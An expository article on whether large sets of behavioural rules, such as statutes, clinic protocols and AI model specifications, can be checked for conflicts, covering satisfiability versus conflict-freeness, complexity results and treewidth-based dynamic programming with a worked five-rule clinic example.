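# Can large sets of behavioural rules be checked for consistency? Sparse structure, treewidth and the evidence from law and policy

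## What does it mean for a set of behavioural rules to be consistent?

A behavioural rule is an instruction to do or not do something whenever some condition holds. Statutes, hospital protocols and company policies consist largely of such rules, as do model specifications, the documents in which AI developers set out how their models should behave. These lists grow long as their authors keep adding rules, so it is reasonable to ask whether obeying every rule in a list can ever be impossible.

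A set of rules can be inconsistent even when no single rule is faulty. *Detecting Inconsistencies in Model Specifications with LLM-as-Verifier Reasoning* (Xie, Pawagi and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from the Model Spec that OpenAI publishes for its own models. Under one rule, a model that transforms a text must not change anything the user did not ask it to change. Under another, code for functional use should run without syntax errors. Suppose a user submits a program that contains a syntax error, asks for explanatory comments, and wants only code in reply. The model breaks the first rule if it fixes the error and the second if it doesn't.

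A rule set is *conflict-free* if, in every possible situation, at least one action obeys all the rules that apply. This is the kind of consistency that matters to whoever has to follow the rules. A concrete situation in which no action obeys all the rules that apply is a *witness situation*.

Hamblin (1972), in *Quandaries and the Logic of Rules*, used "quandary" for a situation in which a person cannot act without breaking a rule. In his example, one sign in a parking lot says to leave the keys in the dash and another says to remove the ignition key. Doing nothing also counts as an action, so it cannot get a person out of a quandary.

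A permission that conflicts with a duty does not force anyone to break a rule, because nobody has to use a permission. Hamblin imagines a pass that entitles its holder to go anywhere on a site and also bars him from the security areas. The pass contradicts itself, but the holder breaks no rule by staying out of those areas. *Normative Inconsistency* (Payette, 2018) explains that the logician G. H. von Wright nevertheless counted a duty together with a permission to omit it as inconsistent. That is a fair criticism of the drafting, but a checker looking for situations where someone must break a rule can ignore permissions, except where they act as exceptions to a duty.

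### Five rules for a clinic

Suppose an assistant, human or software, handles patient records at a clinic. Four *situation variables* describe the circumstances: there is an emergency (e), the patient is a minor (m), there is consent to sharing the record (c), and a legal hold applies to the file (l). Each is true or false, and the assistant does not control which. Three *action variables* describe what the assistant does: share the record (s), log the sharing (g), and notify the guardian (n). The clinic has five rules.

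| Rule | In words | As a clause |
|---|---|---|
| R1 | If there is an emergency, share the record | ¬e ∨ s |
| R2 | If the patient is a minor and there is no consent, do not share | ¬m ∨ c ∨ ¬s |
| R3 | If you share the record, log it | ¬s ∨ g |
| R4 | If you log it, notify the guardian | ¬g ∨ n |
| R5 | If there is a legal hold, do not notify the guardian | ¬l ∨ ¬n |

The last column uses ¬ for "not" and ∨ for "or". The translation works because "if A then B" fails only when A is true and B is false, which makes it equivalent to "not A, or B". A *clause* is a set of variables or negated variables joined by "or". Some rules need more than one clause. For example, "In an emergency, share the record and log it" becomes two, one for each duty. In R3 and R4 the condition is itself something the assistant does, so one duty can trigger another.

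The satisfiability problem, or *SAT*, is to decide whether the variables can be set to true or false so that every clause in a list is true. The Tseitin transformation efficiently converts any true-or-false formula into clauses without changing whether it has a solution, so working with clauses loses little generality. SAT is the textbook example of a problem that is hard in the worst case, but *The Silent (R)evolution of SAT* describes how solvers have become good enough for everyday use in checking hardware and software. The obvious plan is therefore to translate the rules into clauses and run a solver to see whether a solution exists.

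### Why a satisfiable rule set can still fail

The plan gives the wrong answer for the clinic. Every clause in the table contains at least one negated variable, so setting all seven variables to false makes every clause true. The rule set is therefore *satisfiable*, meaning that at least one combination of situation and action obeys every rule. But in this combination there is no emergency, no minor and no legal hold, and the assistant does nothing. SAT treats all the variables alike, so a solution can set the situation as well as the action, and a rule set passes if its rules can all be obeyed in just one situation, such as this one.

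The two notions differ in one quantifier. Write x for the situation, y for the action and R(x, y) for "action y obeys every rule in situation x". Then:

- satisfiable means that there is an x and there is a y such that R(x, y);
- conflict-free means that for every x there is a y such that R(x, y).

Four situation variables give sixteen situations, few enough to check by hand. In the eight without an emergency, doing nothing obeys all five rules. In the other eight, R1 requires the assistant to share, R3 then requires it to log, and R4 requires it to notify. The only candidate action is therefore to do all three, which breaks R2 if the patient is a minor without consent and breaks R5 if there is a legal hold. Five of the eight emergency situations are witness situations. Counting solutions would not have revealed these conflicts, because 22 of the 128 combinations of situation and action obey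 every rule, and 19 of those 22 have no emergency.

Under a somewhat stricter test, it must be possible for each rule's condition to arise without any rule being violated. In *Analyzing and Debugging Normative Requirements via Satisfiability Checking*, Feng, Townsend and colleagues (2024) call it a *vacuous conflict* when triggering a rule leads to a violation in every situation, and a *situational conflict* when it does so only in some. The clinic's rules also pass the test for vacuous conflicts, since neither an emergency nor a legal hold forces a violation by itself.

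Situational conflicts can depend on timing. Feng and colleagues construct an example in which a care robot must open the curtains within 40 minutes of calling support, but must not open them for 30 minutes after a certain request. If the request comes right after the call, the robot still has ten minutes to open the curtains once the ban ends. If it comes ten minutes later and the curtains are still closed, the ban lasts until the deadline, so the robot cannot obey both rules. *Operationalizing Human Values in the Requirements Engineering Process of Ethics-Aware Autonomous Systems* (2026) reports a similar case, found with the same group's checking tool, LEGOS-SLEEC. A patient's consent settings change while a system is monitoring the patient outdoors. Continuing violates the new consent, and stopping breaches the duty to monitor.

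The same gap between the two notions arises in law. *Towards Automating Inconsistency Checking of Legal Texts* (Libal and Novotná, 2020) gives an example of two norms that apply if the world has ended, one permitting smoking a cigarette and the other forbidding it. The pair passes a plain consistency check because the world may not have ended, and the contradiction appears only when the end of the world is added as a fact. (Strictly, a person who does not smoke breaks neither norm. The example would be a true quandary if the first norm required smoking.) The paper's remedy is to assume plausible facts, one scenario at a time, and rerun the check. For the clinic, that means fixing the four situation variables and solving SAT over only the three action variables.

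Computer scientists who design reactive systems, which are programs that must keep responding to outside inputs, distinguish "satisfiable" requirements from "realizable" ones. *The Challenges in Specifying and Explaining Synthesized Implementations of Reactive Systems* (2019) describes an arbiter that controls access to a shared resource. It must grant requests, but not while an input signal is off. These requirements are satisfiable, because the arbiter can meet both as long as the signal comes on now and then. But they are not realizable, because the arbiter does not control the signal, and no design can meet both if it stays off.

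Whether rules conflict depends on which situations count as possible. *Structural Similarity of Boundary Conditions and an Efficient Local Search Algorithm* (2021) uses the standard example from requirements engineering, a mine pump that must run when the water is high and must be off when there is methane. These goals conflict only when both conditions hold, so there would be no conflict in a mine where they could never occur together. A checker therefore needs facts about which situations are possible, and can add them as further clauses about the situation variables. If a legal hold could never coincide with an emergency, four of the clinic's five witness situations would be ruled out.

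Some conflicts can arguably be excused. Hamblin called a rule set *absolutely* quandary-free if no circumstance could produce a quandary, which matches conflict-free, but he allowed that many practical rule sets fall short of this. For example, a bridge player who has put two cards on one trick will have no card for the last one, but only because he has already broken a rule, so the rules of bridge are not at fault. Hamblin's weakest standard, *minimal* quandary-freedom, requires only that everyone could act in a way that prevents quandaries, and is close to satisfiability. The clinic's conflicts can't be excused in the same way, because emergencies and legal holds come from outside, however well the assistant has behaved.

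### Conflicts that no pair of rules contains

The clinic's five witness situations come from two separate conflicts. R1 and R2 conflict in an emergency when the patient is a minor without consent, because one rule requires sharing and the other forbids it. This is the kind of conflict people usually have in mind, and anyone who reads the two rules side by side will see it.

The other clash needs four rules. In an emergency with a legal hold, R1 leads to sharing, R3 to logging and R4 to notifying the guardian, which R5 forbids. Take away any one of the four and the assistant can obey the other three. Without R1 it can keep the record to itself. Without R3 it can share and not log, without R4 it can log and not notify, and without R5 it simply notifies. (If the patient is an adult, R2 plays no part in any of this.)

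A checker that compares rules two at a time tests ten pairs and flags only R1 with R2. If the clinic then adds "except in an emergency" to R2, all ten pairs pass, and so do all ten groups of three. But the full set of rules still fails in four of the sixteen situations, all of them emergencies with a legal hold.

Once the facts of the situation are fixed, logicians call a group like R1, R3, R4 and R5 a *minimal unsatisfiable subset*, meaning that the group is inconsistent but every smaller selection from it is consistent. *Global Consistency Repair for Natural-Language Claim Sets* (He, Kirschbaum and Kasiviswanathan, 2026) studies such subsets in collections of factual claims. It proves that for any N of three or more there is a set of N(N−1)/2 statements in which every pair is consistent but the whole set is not. In the smallest case, three colleagues must each work one of two shifts, and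 each of the three statements forbids a different pair from sharing a shift. Any two of these statements can hold together, but all three cannot.

A checker also can't rely on testing only groups of rules up to some fixed size. He and colleagues also describe a chain of claims in which each true-or-false value must be either equal or opposite to the one before it, with a last claim that the final value equals the first. The chain is consistent exactly when the number of "opposite" links is even. Changing any single link from "equal" to "opposite" changes whether the whole set is consistent, so an inconsistency need not show up in any small part of it.

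Pairwise checking is still common, mostly because checking larger groups takes much more work. Feng and colleagues note that some earlier analysis of rules like theirs covered only interactions between two rules. Xie and colleagues define an inconsistency as a relation between two rules, so their definition excludes conflicts like the clinic's four-rule chain, however good the checker is. They extracted 405 rules from the Model Spec, which makes 81,810 pairs, and judged even that too many to go through one by one. There would be about 1.1 billion groups of four. The conflicts a pairwise check finds are real, but finding none rules out only conflicts between two rules.

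### The rules as a graph

The alternative is to test the whole set at once, and how hard that is depends a good deal on which rules share variables. *Short Resolution Refutations for CNFs with Bounded Weighted Incidence Treewidth* (Li, 2026) uses the two standard ways of representing this sharing as a graph.

The *primal graph* has one point for each variable and a line between any two variables that occur in the same clause. The clinic's graph has seven points and seven of the 21 possible lines. R2 joins m, c and s in a triangle, and R1 joins e to s. The other three lines form a path from s through g and n to l.

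The *incidence graph* has a point for each variable and a point for each clause, and a line joins each variable to every clause it occurs in. The clinic's graph has twelve points, eleven lines and no loops, so it is a tree.

The primal and incidence graphs differ most when clauses are long. The primal graph joins every pair of variables in a clause, so a clause with ten variables produces 45 lines. The incidence graph joins the clause to each of its variables, which produces only ten. This difference matters for legal and policy rules, where a single duty may have many conditions.

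In the primal graph, the four-rule conflict forms a path from e through s, g and n to l. R1 and R5 are at opposite ends of this path and share no variables, so comparing them directly doesn't reveal the conflict. If the graph has disconnected parts, no minimal conflict can span two of them, and a checker can treat each part separately.

Checking all sixteen situations was easy, but each further yes-or-no fact doubles the number, and forty facts give about a trillion. Following the consequences of an emergency along one strand of the graph was enough to find both clashes in the clinic's rules, without listing every situation. Some algorithms exploit this kind of structure systematically. They are fast when the graph is close to a tree, and researchers measure this closeness with a number called treewidth. The remaining question is whether the graphs for real statutes, machine-readable policies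 and model specifications have low enough treewidth for the check to be feasible at their actual size.

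## How hard is checking consistency in the worst case?

Complexity theory measures a problem's difficulty by how the best algorithm's running time grows with the size of the input, taking the hardest input of each size. Here the input is the list of rules. By this measure, checking whether anyone can ever obey all the rules at once is hard, and checking whether the rules can ever conflict is harder still.

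### Four questions about one rule set

It is easy to check whether a given action obeys every rule in a given situation. A checker reads through the list of rules once, so its running time is proportional to the list's length. This puts the task in the class *P*, which contains the problems that an algorithm can solve in time at most some fixed power of the input size. Computer scientists commonly use P as a stand-in for "feasible".

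No known method for deciding whether a rule set is satisfiable is fast on every input. But a "yes" is easy to prove by naming a situation and an action that anyone can check against the rules. *NP* is the class of problems whose "yes" answers have short proofs of this kind. Stephen Cook proved in 1971 that SAT is *NP-complete*, which means that it belongs to NP and that every other problem in NP translates efficiently into it. A fast algorithm for SAT would therefore give a fast algorithm for every problem in NP, and P would equal NP, which few computer scientists believe.

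A related problem is to decide whether every action in a given situation breaks some rule. Here a "no" answer has a short proof, namely an action that obeys all the rules. Problems whose "no" answers have short proofs form the class *coNP*. For the clinic, following the consequences of an emergency was enough to confirm each witness situation. In general the problem is coNP-complete, and there may be no such shortcut.

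Checking consistency combines the last two questions by asking whether there is a situation in which every action breaks some rule. Even if someone names such a situation, checking that every action in it breaks a rule is itself a coNP problem. Questions of the form "is there an x such that for every y ..." belong to the *second level of the polynomial hierarchy*, written Σ₂ᵖ. The hierarchy sorts problems by how often "there is" and "for every" alternate, with NP and coNP on the first level. Asking whether a rule set is conflict-free is the same question with yes and no swapped.

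Searching for a witness situation is also complete for the second level. The proof starts from the standard complete problem there, which is to decide, for a formula Φ with two groups of variables, p and q, whether some setting of the p's makes Φ true for every setting of the q's. This problem stays complete when Φ is a list of terms joined by "or", each term being three literals (variables or negated variables) joined by "and". The p's become situation variables, the q's become action variables, and each term becomes a rule against making it true. For example, the term "p₁ and q₁ and not q₂" becomes "if p₁ holds and you do q₁, also do q₂". In a given situation, an action obeys all the rules exactly when it makes every term, and therefore Φ, false. A situation leaves no permissible action exactly when its setting of the p's makes Φ true for every setting of the q's, so a fast checker for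 witness situations would give a fast way to solve every problem on the second level.

A SAT solver can test one situation per run, but covering all of them this way soon takes too many runs. The Tseitin transformation, which turns complicated rules into clauses, adds helper variables that have to count as actions. If they count as part of the situation, the checker will report "witness situations" in which the helpers merely have the wrong values.

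### Where the hardness comes from

Many rule sets are much easier to check than this. Suppose every rule has the form "if these facts hold, do this one thing" or "if these facts hold, do not do this one thing", where the condition is a list of situation facts joined by "and". The clinic's R1, R2 and R5 have this form. Call two conditions compatible if neither requires a fact that the other requires to be absent. (A checker can drop any rule whose condition contradicts itself, because that rule never applies.) Then a witness situation exists if and only if one rule requires an action that another forbids and their conditions are compatible.

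If two rules have compatible conditions and make opposite demands, then every action breaks one of them in any situation where both conditions hold. Conversely, if no such pair exists, then no two rules that apply in the same situation make opposite demands, because their conditions both hold there and are therefore compatible. The assistant can then do everything the applicable rules require, leave out everything they forbid, and decide the rest freely.

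So for rules of this form, comparing every pair finds every inconsistency. With n rules there are n(n−1)/2 pairs, and each comparison is quick. A computer would take well under a second to compare the 81,810 pairs of Model Spec rules, if the rules had this form and someone had already translated them. The form also covers rules with "or" in the condition or "and" in the demand, since each of these splits into several simple rules.

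R3 and R4 do not fit, because their conditions are actions. Links of this kind are enough to bring the hardness back. Take any list of m clauses about situation facts, with three literals in each, and introduce actions a₀, a₁, ..., aₘ with the following rules:

- always do a₀;
- for each clause number j and each literal in that clause: if the literal is true and you do aⱼ₋₁, do aⱼ;
- never do aₘ.

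In a situation that makes all the clauses true, every link in the chain holds, so the assistant must do the forbidden aₘ. If some clause j is false, the chain breaks there, and the assistant can obey every rule by doing everything up to aⱼ₋₁ and then stopping. The 3m + 2 rules therefore have a witness situation exactly when the original clauses are satisfiable, and deciding whether they are is NP-complete. The chain is a longer version of the clinic's path from sharing to logging to notifying, with conditions attached to each step.

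Chains like this don't return the problem to the second level of the polynomial hierarchy, though. Once the situation is fixed, tracing a chain takes very little time, so a proposed witness situation is easy to check. Even a single situation becomes hard to check when rules leave choices, such as "in an emergency, share the record or call a colleague", because enough overlapping choices turn the search for a permissible action into a SAT problem.

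Checking can also be hard when all the rules have the simple form, if background facts restrict which situations are possible. Suppose one rule requires always sharing and another forbids ever sharing. They conflict if any situation is possible, and when the background facts are complicated, deciding whether one is possible is again SAT. This is a milder problem in practice because every conflict is still between two rules, so the checker can make the same pairwise comparisons and run a SAT solver on each pair that might conflict. If every background fact involves only two variables, as in "a legal hold never coincides with an emergency", even that step is fast, because SAT with at most two literals per clause is in P.

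### Results for established formalisms

Researchers in law and computer science have proved similar results for the formal systems they use to represent rules. *Input/output logic* writes a rule as a pair (a, x), read as "given a, x is obligatory", so a set of rules takes facts as input and gives obligations as output. Sun and Robaldo, in *On the Complexity of Input/Output Logic*, studied eight versions of it. For six of them, deciding whether the obligations that follow from given facts are consistent is NP-complete. For the other two, the problem is NP-hard (at least as hard as every problem in NP) and can be solved with a number of SAT queries polynomial in the input size.

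The theorem would hold even for a rulebook with one rule. Both halves of a pair can be formulas of any complexity, so a single unconditional obligation to make some formula true is consistent exactly when that formula is satisfiable.

The problem reaches the second level when the question is what remains obligatory after a conflict. Sun and Robaldo give the example of a dinner with three rules: if Alice is invited, Bob must be too; if Bob is, Carol must be; and if Carol is, Alice must not be. Once Alice is invited, the three rules conflict, but any two are consistent, so each pair is a largest consistent selection. "Credulous" reasoning accepts whatever follows from at least one such selection, so the host must invite Bob and Carol. "Sceptical" reasoning accepts only what follows from all of them, so the host need not invite anyone else. The number of selections can grow exponentially with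 the number of rules, and both kinds of reasoning are complete for the second level (credulous for Σ₂ᵖ and sceptical for Π₂ᵖ).

Sun and Robaldo's result on "dynamic permission" is closest to the search for witness situations. Something is dynamically permitted if forbidding it would make the rules clash under some consistent set of facts, so a checker has to find those facts. They state that deciding this is also complete for the second level, but the printed proof of hardness has a gap. It uses a rule that makes something impossible obligatory whenever a formula Φ is true. Any facts that make Φ true trigger this rule, so the construction only tests whether Φ is satisfiable, which is an NP question. Replacing that rule with an unconditional obligation to make Φ false repairs the proof, at least for the versions of the logic in which obligations are not reused as facts.

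Companies usually ask instead whether a procedure they already have complies with the rules. *Proving Regulatory Compliance* (Colombo Tosatto, Governatori and van Beest, 2022) models a procedure as a loop-free flowchart of tasks, each of which makes certain statements true or false. The flowchart can branch, so it can have many possible executions. An obligation has a requirement, and may also have a trigger that brings it into force and a deadline that ends it. Some obligations require a statement to become true at least once before the deadline, and others require it to stay true for as long as the obligation is in force.

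Deciding whether every execution complies is coNP-complete even for one obligation that is always in force. The proof starts from a formula and builds a procedure with one branch point per variable, which sets that variable to true or false. With n variables, the procedure has 2ⁿ possible executions, one for each way of setting the variables. The obligation is that the formula must hold at all times. The procedure complies in every execution exactly when the formula is true under every setting, and deciding that is a standard coNP-complete problem.

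The difficulty again comes from allowing a complicated formula inside one rule. Colombo Tosatto, Governatori and Van Beest (2020), in *Business Process Full Compliance with Respect to a Set of Conditional Obligation*, consider obligations whose parts are all single literals, such as "the file is encrypted". For these they give a polynomial-time algorithm, which looks for an execution that violates some obligation. It represents the nested blocks of the flowchart as a tree, evaluates the individual tasks, and combines the results step by step towards the root. The 2022 paper puts these and earlier results together:

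| Obligations | Do all executions comply? | Does at least one comply? |
|---|---|---|
| One, always in force, literals only | P | P |
| Several, always in force, literals only | P | NP-complete |
| One, conditional, literals only | P | unknown as of 2022 |
| Several, conditional, literals only | P | NP-complete |
| Any of the above, but with formulas | coNP-complete | NP-complete |

The second row is the most instructive for the consistency of rules. The obligations and procedures are the same in both columns, yet one question is easy and the other is hard. To establish that all executions comply with all obligations, a checker can test each obligation separately, since a single violation of any of them makes the answer no. To find one execution that complies with every obligation, the checker has to consider them together, because each obligation may be satisfied by some execution even when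 no execution satisfies them all. Conflict-freeness requires this joint search in every situation.

A compliance check therefore cannot replace a consistency check. It could show that a clinic that shares, logs and notifies during a legal hold breaks R5, but not that every other procedure would also break a rule.

The most encouraging result is for *defeasible logic*, in which rules can have exceptions and some rules take priority over others. Maher's *Propositional Defeasible Logic has Linear Complexity* shows that a program can compute every conclusion of a rule set in time proportional to the number of symbols in it. The algorithm starts from the given facts and, whenever it proves a statement, deletes that statement from the conditions of all the rules. Once a rule has no conditions left, its conclusion has support. When the algorithm establishes that a statement can't be proved, it deletes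 the rules that depend on that statement. It deletes each symbol at most once, so the total time is linear. By contrast, sceptical reasoning in default logic, an older system for rules with exceptions, is coNP-hard even for very simple rules.

Maher attributes the speed partly to the "static and local" nature of conflict in this logic. A statement can conflict only with its own negation, so the rules to compare are known in advance. Sun and Robaldo attribute the low complexity of a version of defeasible logic for obligations and permissions to its use of literals in place of full formulas. That can't be the whole explanation, since some problems in the table are NP-complete even with literals only, and the chain of actions above also uses only literals. The bigger difference is that the algorithm receives the facts and works forward from them, so it never has to search for facts that would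 cause a conflict.

Each run of the program covers only one situation. Suppose the clinic enters its rules as defeasible rules with no priorities, along with the facts that there is an emergency, a legal hold and an adult patient. The program concludes that the assistant should share the record and log the sharing. It finds one rule for notifying the guardian and one against, so it draws neither conclusion. If the clinic gives R5 priority over R4, the program concludes that the assistant should not notify the guardian. With or without the priority, the clinic would have to run the program on the other fifteen situations to find out whether the rules ever clash, and a larger rule set has far too many situations for that, however fast each run is. The priority also changes the rules, because it makes the legal hold an exception to R4. That is a sensible way to fix the conflict once somebody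 has noticed it.

### What the hardness means for AI systems

Young (2026), in *NP-Hard Lower Bound Complexity for Semantic Self-Verification*, applies this kind of result to AI systems that follow written principles. The model consists of ambiguous terms, each with two possible meanings, and constraints on which meanings can go together. Young proves that deciding whether some choice of meanings satisfies all the constraints is NP-complete. The proof translates each variable of a SAT problem into a term and each clause into a constraint, so the problem is essentially SAT. It corresponds to satisfiability rather than conflict-freeness, because one acceptable reading is enough and the model does not include situations.

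Young's illustration has three principles, each with two possible readings. "Helpful" can mean providing what users ask for or serving their best interests, "honest" can mean not stating falsehoods or actively correcting misconceptions, and "privacy" can mean not sharing data or not recording conversations. One constraint is that a system that provides what users ask for needs the conversation history, so it cannot also refuse to record conversations. The other is that a system that corrects misconceptions must read "helpful" as serving users' best interests. Five of the eight combinations satisfy both constraints. Each constraint links only two terms, so a problem of this kind stays easy however many principles there are. The five acceptable combinations differ on all three words, and Young conjectures that detecting such ambiguity is harder than finding one acceptable combination.

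Young derives a "response-time heuristic" from the theorem: an AI system that answers complex questions about its principles quickly cannot be verifying its interpretation completely. I don't think this follows from the theorem. NP-hardness means that, unless P equals NP, every algorithm is slow on some inputs as the inputs grow. It doesn't set a minimum time for any particular set of principles. A developer could also check a fixed set once, before deployment, and store the result. NP-hardness by itself doesn't imply exponential running time either.

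Young makes a related argument about Constitutional AI, Anthropic's method of training a model on critiques and revisions that an AI writes using a list of principles. Young argues that these critiques must be heuristic guesses because full verification is intractable. They very probably are heuristic, but that is because a language model does not search exhaustively when it writes a critique, which would be true even if verification were easy.

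Young argues that even if typical cases are manageable, safety depends on the worst case, because attackers look for it. This is reasonable for attackers who can add to the rules, for instance by giving a system a long list of interlocking instructions. The argument is weaker for a published set of principles, because its authors choose the wording and so determine the size of the problem. An attacker who chooses the situation only fixes some of the variables in that problem.

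The paper's practical advice is sounder. Young suggests writing principles that overlap as little as possible and in which one conclusion triggers the next, so that a system doesn't have to search through combinations. Such rules make it quick to work out what to do in a given situation, but they don't make it easy to find every situation in which they clash, because the NP-complete chain above consists entirely of rules of this kind.

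The argument extends from rules to ethics as a whole only if a moral agent is held to a demanding standard. An agent that judges actions by their outcomes may have to compare combinations of actions, and n possible actions give 2ⁿ combinations. If it must also plan under uncertainty with only partial information, the standard version of the problem is PSPACE-complete, which makes it at least as hard as any problem in the polynomial hierarchy. So if "perfect" means finding the exact optimum quickly on every possible input, a perfect moral agent is almost certainly impossible, but people don't meet that standard either. The result doesn't settle how well an agent can do with approximate answers, or on the much smaller range of problems it actually faces.

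A proof that checking consistency is hard in the worst case doesn't show that real rule sets are hard to check. The proof only has to construct some difficult inputs, and these can look quite unlike anything a legislator or a company would write. Sun and Robaldo remain optimistic about their logic despite its complexity, partly because solvers perform well in practice on NP-hard problems.

In the chain of actions, for example, the problem is hard because the same situation fact appears in many links that are far apart, perhaps required to be true in one and false in another. If each fact appeared in only one link, a checker could make every link hold separately and would find a witness situation at once. When facts are shared, a checker working along the chain has to keep track of every fact it has already used that appears again later. If there are only a few of these at any point, there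 are few combinations to track, and even a very long chain is easy to check.

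## How does tree-like structure make the check fast?

Rule sets that branch like a tree can be as easy to check as a simple chain. The checker works through the rules a few variables at a time, records which settings of those variables are still possible, and discards the rest. Treewidth measures how many variables the checker has to handle at once.

### Tree decompositions

A *tree decomposition* of a graph is a tree whose nodes are groups of the graph's points, called *bags*. Samer and Szeider, in *A Fixed-Parameter Algorithm for #SAT with Parameter Incidence Treewidth*, give three conditions that the bags must meet:

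1. Every point of the graph is in at least one bag.
2. For every line of the graph, at least one bag contains both of its ends.
3. If two bags contain the same point, so does every bag on the path between them.

The *width* of a decomposition is the size of its largest bag minus one, and the *treewidth* of a graph is the smallest width of any of its decompositions. Subtracting one gives trees a treewidth of 1, since each line needs a bag containing both its ends. A cycle of any length has treewidth 2. One decomposition with this width puts the same point in every bag and adds the two ends of each remaining line in turn. In a clique, every point has a line to every other, so all the points have to share a bag. A clique of n points therefore has treewidth n − 1, the highest possible for a graph with n points.

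A graph can have few lines per point and still have high treewidth. In a square grid, no point has more than four lines, yet the treewidth grows with the length of the grid's side. So limiting each variable to a few rules doesn't guarantee low treewidth.

The clinic's primal graph has a decomposition into five bags, which form a path:

{m, c, s} – {e, s} – {s, g} – {g, n} – {n, l}

The largest bag has three variables, so the width is 2. No decomposition has a smaller width, because R2 joins m, c and s in a triangle, and a triangle has to fit into one bag. For the same reason, the variables of any clause, however long, all appear together in some bag, so a checker can test each rule inside a single bag.

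### Filling in the tables

In a situation with an emergency, a legal hold and an adult patient who has not consented, e and l are true and m and c are false. The checker must find out whether any setting of s, g and n obeys all five rules. It uses *dynamic programming*, which means solving each small part of a problem once, storing the answers in tables and building larger answers from them.

The checker picks one bag as the root, here {e, s}, and works towards it from both ends of the path. At each bag, it lists the possible settings of the bag's variables in a table. It deletes any row that breaks one of the bag's rules or conflicts with the values passed on from an earlier bag. It then passes the next bag the remaining values of the variable the two bags share.

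| Bag | Rule tested | Surviving rows | Passed on |
|---|---|---|---|
| {n, l} | R5 | n false | n false |
| {g, n} | R4 | g false, n false | g false |
| {s, g} | R3 | s false, g false | s false |
| {m, c, s} | R2 | s false; s true | s false or true |
| {e, s} | R1 | none | |

The legal hold rules out notifying the guardian, which rules out logging, which rules out sharing. At the root, R1 requires sharing because there is an emergency, but the only value of s passed up from {s, g} is false. The last table is empty, so no action obeys all the rules and this is a witness situation. The checker has found the four-rule conflict without comparing R1 with R5.

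Without the legal hold, both values of n would survive the first table, and a row with s true would survive at the root. The checker could then go back through the tables to find a permissible action. Sharing requires logging, and logging requires notifying, so the action would include all three.

The third condition on bags makes it safe to forget variables. Once the checker has left the last bag that contains n, it has already tested every rule about n. The forgotten variables can affect the remaining rules only through the variables that the two neighbouring bags share. For each setting of those shared variables, the checker needs to record in its table only whether some setting of the forgotten ones works. *Dynamic treewidth* (Korhonen, Majewski and colleagues, 2023) describes the rows of such tables as "fingerprints" of partial solutions.

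The method saves work on larger problems, but not for the clinic. The clinic's five tables have fourteen rows in total before any are struck out, and there are only eight possible actions.

### How the work grows with the width

In a decomposition of width k, a bag has at most k + 1 variables, so its table has at most 2^(k+1) rows. A graph with n variables never needs more than n bags. The whole calculation therefore involves at most n × 2^(k+1) rows.

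For a rule set with 300 variables and width 10, the check covers about 614,000 rows, which takes a computer a fraction of a second. At width 40, it covers about 6.6 × 10¹⁴ rows. A computer handling a hundred million rows a second would need about 76 days, and a single full table would take up 275 gigabytes even at one bit per row. Trying every combination of values would mean checking 2³⁰⁰, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰, combinations. Adding one to the width doubles the work, as does doubling the number of variables at the same width.

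A problem is *fixed-parameter tractable* if an algorithm solves it in time f(k) × n^c, where k is a chosen parameter such as treewidth, f is any computable function, and c is a constant independent of k. *An Improved Parameterized Algorithm for Treewidth* (Korhonen and Lokshtanov, 2022) contrasts this with "slicewise polynomial" algorithms, which take time f(k) × n^g(k). Both running times are polynomial for any fixed k, but a slicewise polynomial algorithm can be impractical even when k is small, because its exponent depends on k. With 300 variables and k = 10, an algorithm that takes n^k steps would need about 6 × 10²⁴.

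The row counts above apply when the checker tests a single situation. They also apply when it leaves the situation variables free and tests whether all the rules can be satisfied together in at least one situation. Searching for conflicts across all situations requires more elaborate tables.

### Amending a rule

The tables also let the checker recheck a rule set quickly after a change. Suppose the clinic removes the consent exception from R2, so that the assistant may never share a minor's record. R2 belongs to the bag {m, c, s}, so the checker redoes that bag's table and the one at the root. The other three tables don't depend on R2, so they stay the same. In general, an amendment affects only the tables on the path from the rule's bag to the root.

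That path can be long if the decomposition is a long chain. Korhonen, Majewski and colleagues cite a lemma by Bodlaender and Hagerup that every graph of treewidth k has a decomposition whose height grows only with the logarithm of n, but whose width may be as large as 3k + 2. For k = 10 the width could rise to 32, which would multiply the maximum number of rows per table by about four million.

An amendment can also change the graph. Adding "except in an emergency" to R2 removes the clinic's two-rule conflict but puts e into the same clause as m, c and s. Those four variables now need a common bag, so the treewidth rises from 2 to 3. *Dynamic Treewidth in Logarithmic Time* (Korhonen, 2025) shows how to maintain a decomposition through such changes in time 2^O(k) × log n per added or deleted line, averaged over many changes, where O(k) means "at most some constant times k". But it guarantees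 only a width of at most 9k + 8, which is 98 for a graph of treewidth 10 and far too large for the tables. Rulebooks change slowly enough that it makes more sense to compute a new decomposition after each amendment.

### Rules with many conditions

Long clauses are a problem for the method described so far. A single rule that requires one action whenever nine conditions hold becomes a clause with ten variables. These form a clique in the primal graph, so the treewidth is 9 and the bag's table has 1,024 rows, only one of which breaks the rule. With forty variables, the treewidth would be 39 and the table would have about a trillion rows, still with only one that breaks the rule.

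The incidence graph has a point for each clause as well as each variable, so the same rule becomes a star with the clause in the middle. A star is a tree, so its treewidth is 1 however many conditions the rule has. The clinic's incidence graph is also a tree, so its treewidth is 1, while the clinic's primal treewidth is 2. Samer and Szeider note that the incidence treewidth is at most one more than the primal treewidth, and it can be far lower.

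Their algorithm runs on a decomposition of the incidence graph. It counts the solutions of a list of clauses, which also settles whether there are any. Bags now contain both variables and clauses. Each row of a table gives a value for every variable in the bag and lists the clauses in the bag that are still unsatisfied. Next to this the algorithm stores the number of ways to set the variables seen so far that produce exactly this row. It first rearranges the decomposition so that only one thing changes from each bag to the next:

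- When a variable enters, each row splits into two, one for each value. Any clause that the new value satisfies comes off the unsatisfied list.
- When a clause enters, the algorithm tests it against the values of the variables in the bag.
- When a variable leaves, rows that differ only in its value merge, and the algorithm adds their counts.
- When a clause leaves, the algorithm deletes every row in which it is still unsatisfied, because no later variable occurs in it.
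- When two branches of the tree meet, the algorithm pairs up rows that agree on the variables and multiplies their counts. A clause stays on the unsatisfied list only if neither branch has satisfied it.

The total for the last bag is the number of solutions. The same counting method, applied to the clinic's original five bags with all seven variables free, gives the 22 combinations that obey every rule. The assistant keeps the record private in 16 of them and shares it in 6.

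The running time is O(4^k × k × l × N), where k is the width, l is the length of the longest clause and N is the number of bags. The factor is 4^k instead of 2^k because the algorithm pairs up rows where branches meet and has to consider every pair of unsatisfied lists. An incidence width of 10 therefore takes roughly as much time per bag as a primal width of 20. The incidence graph is the better choice when clauses are long enough for it to cut the width by half or more.

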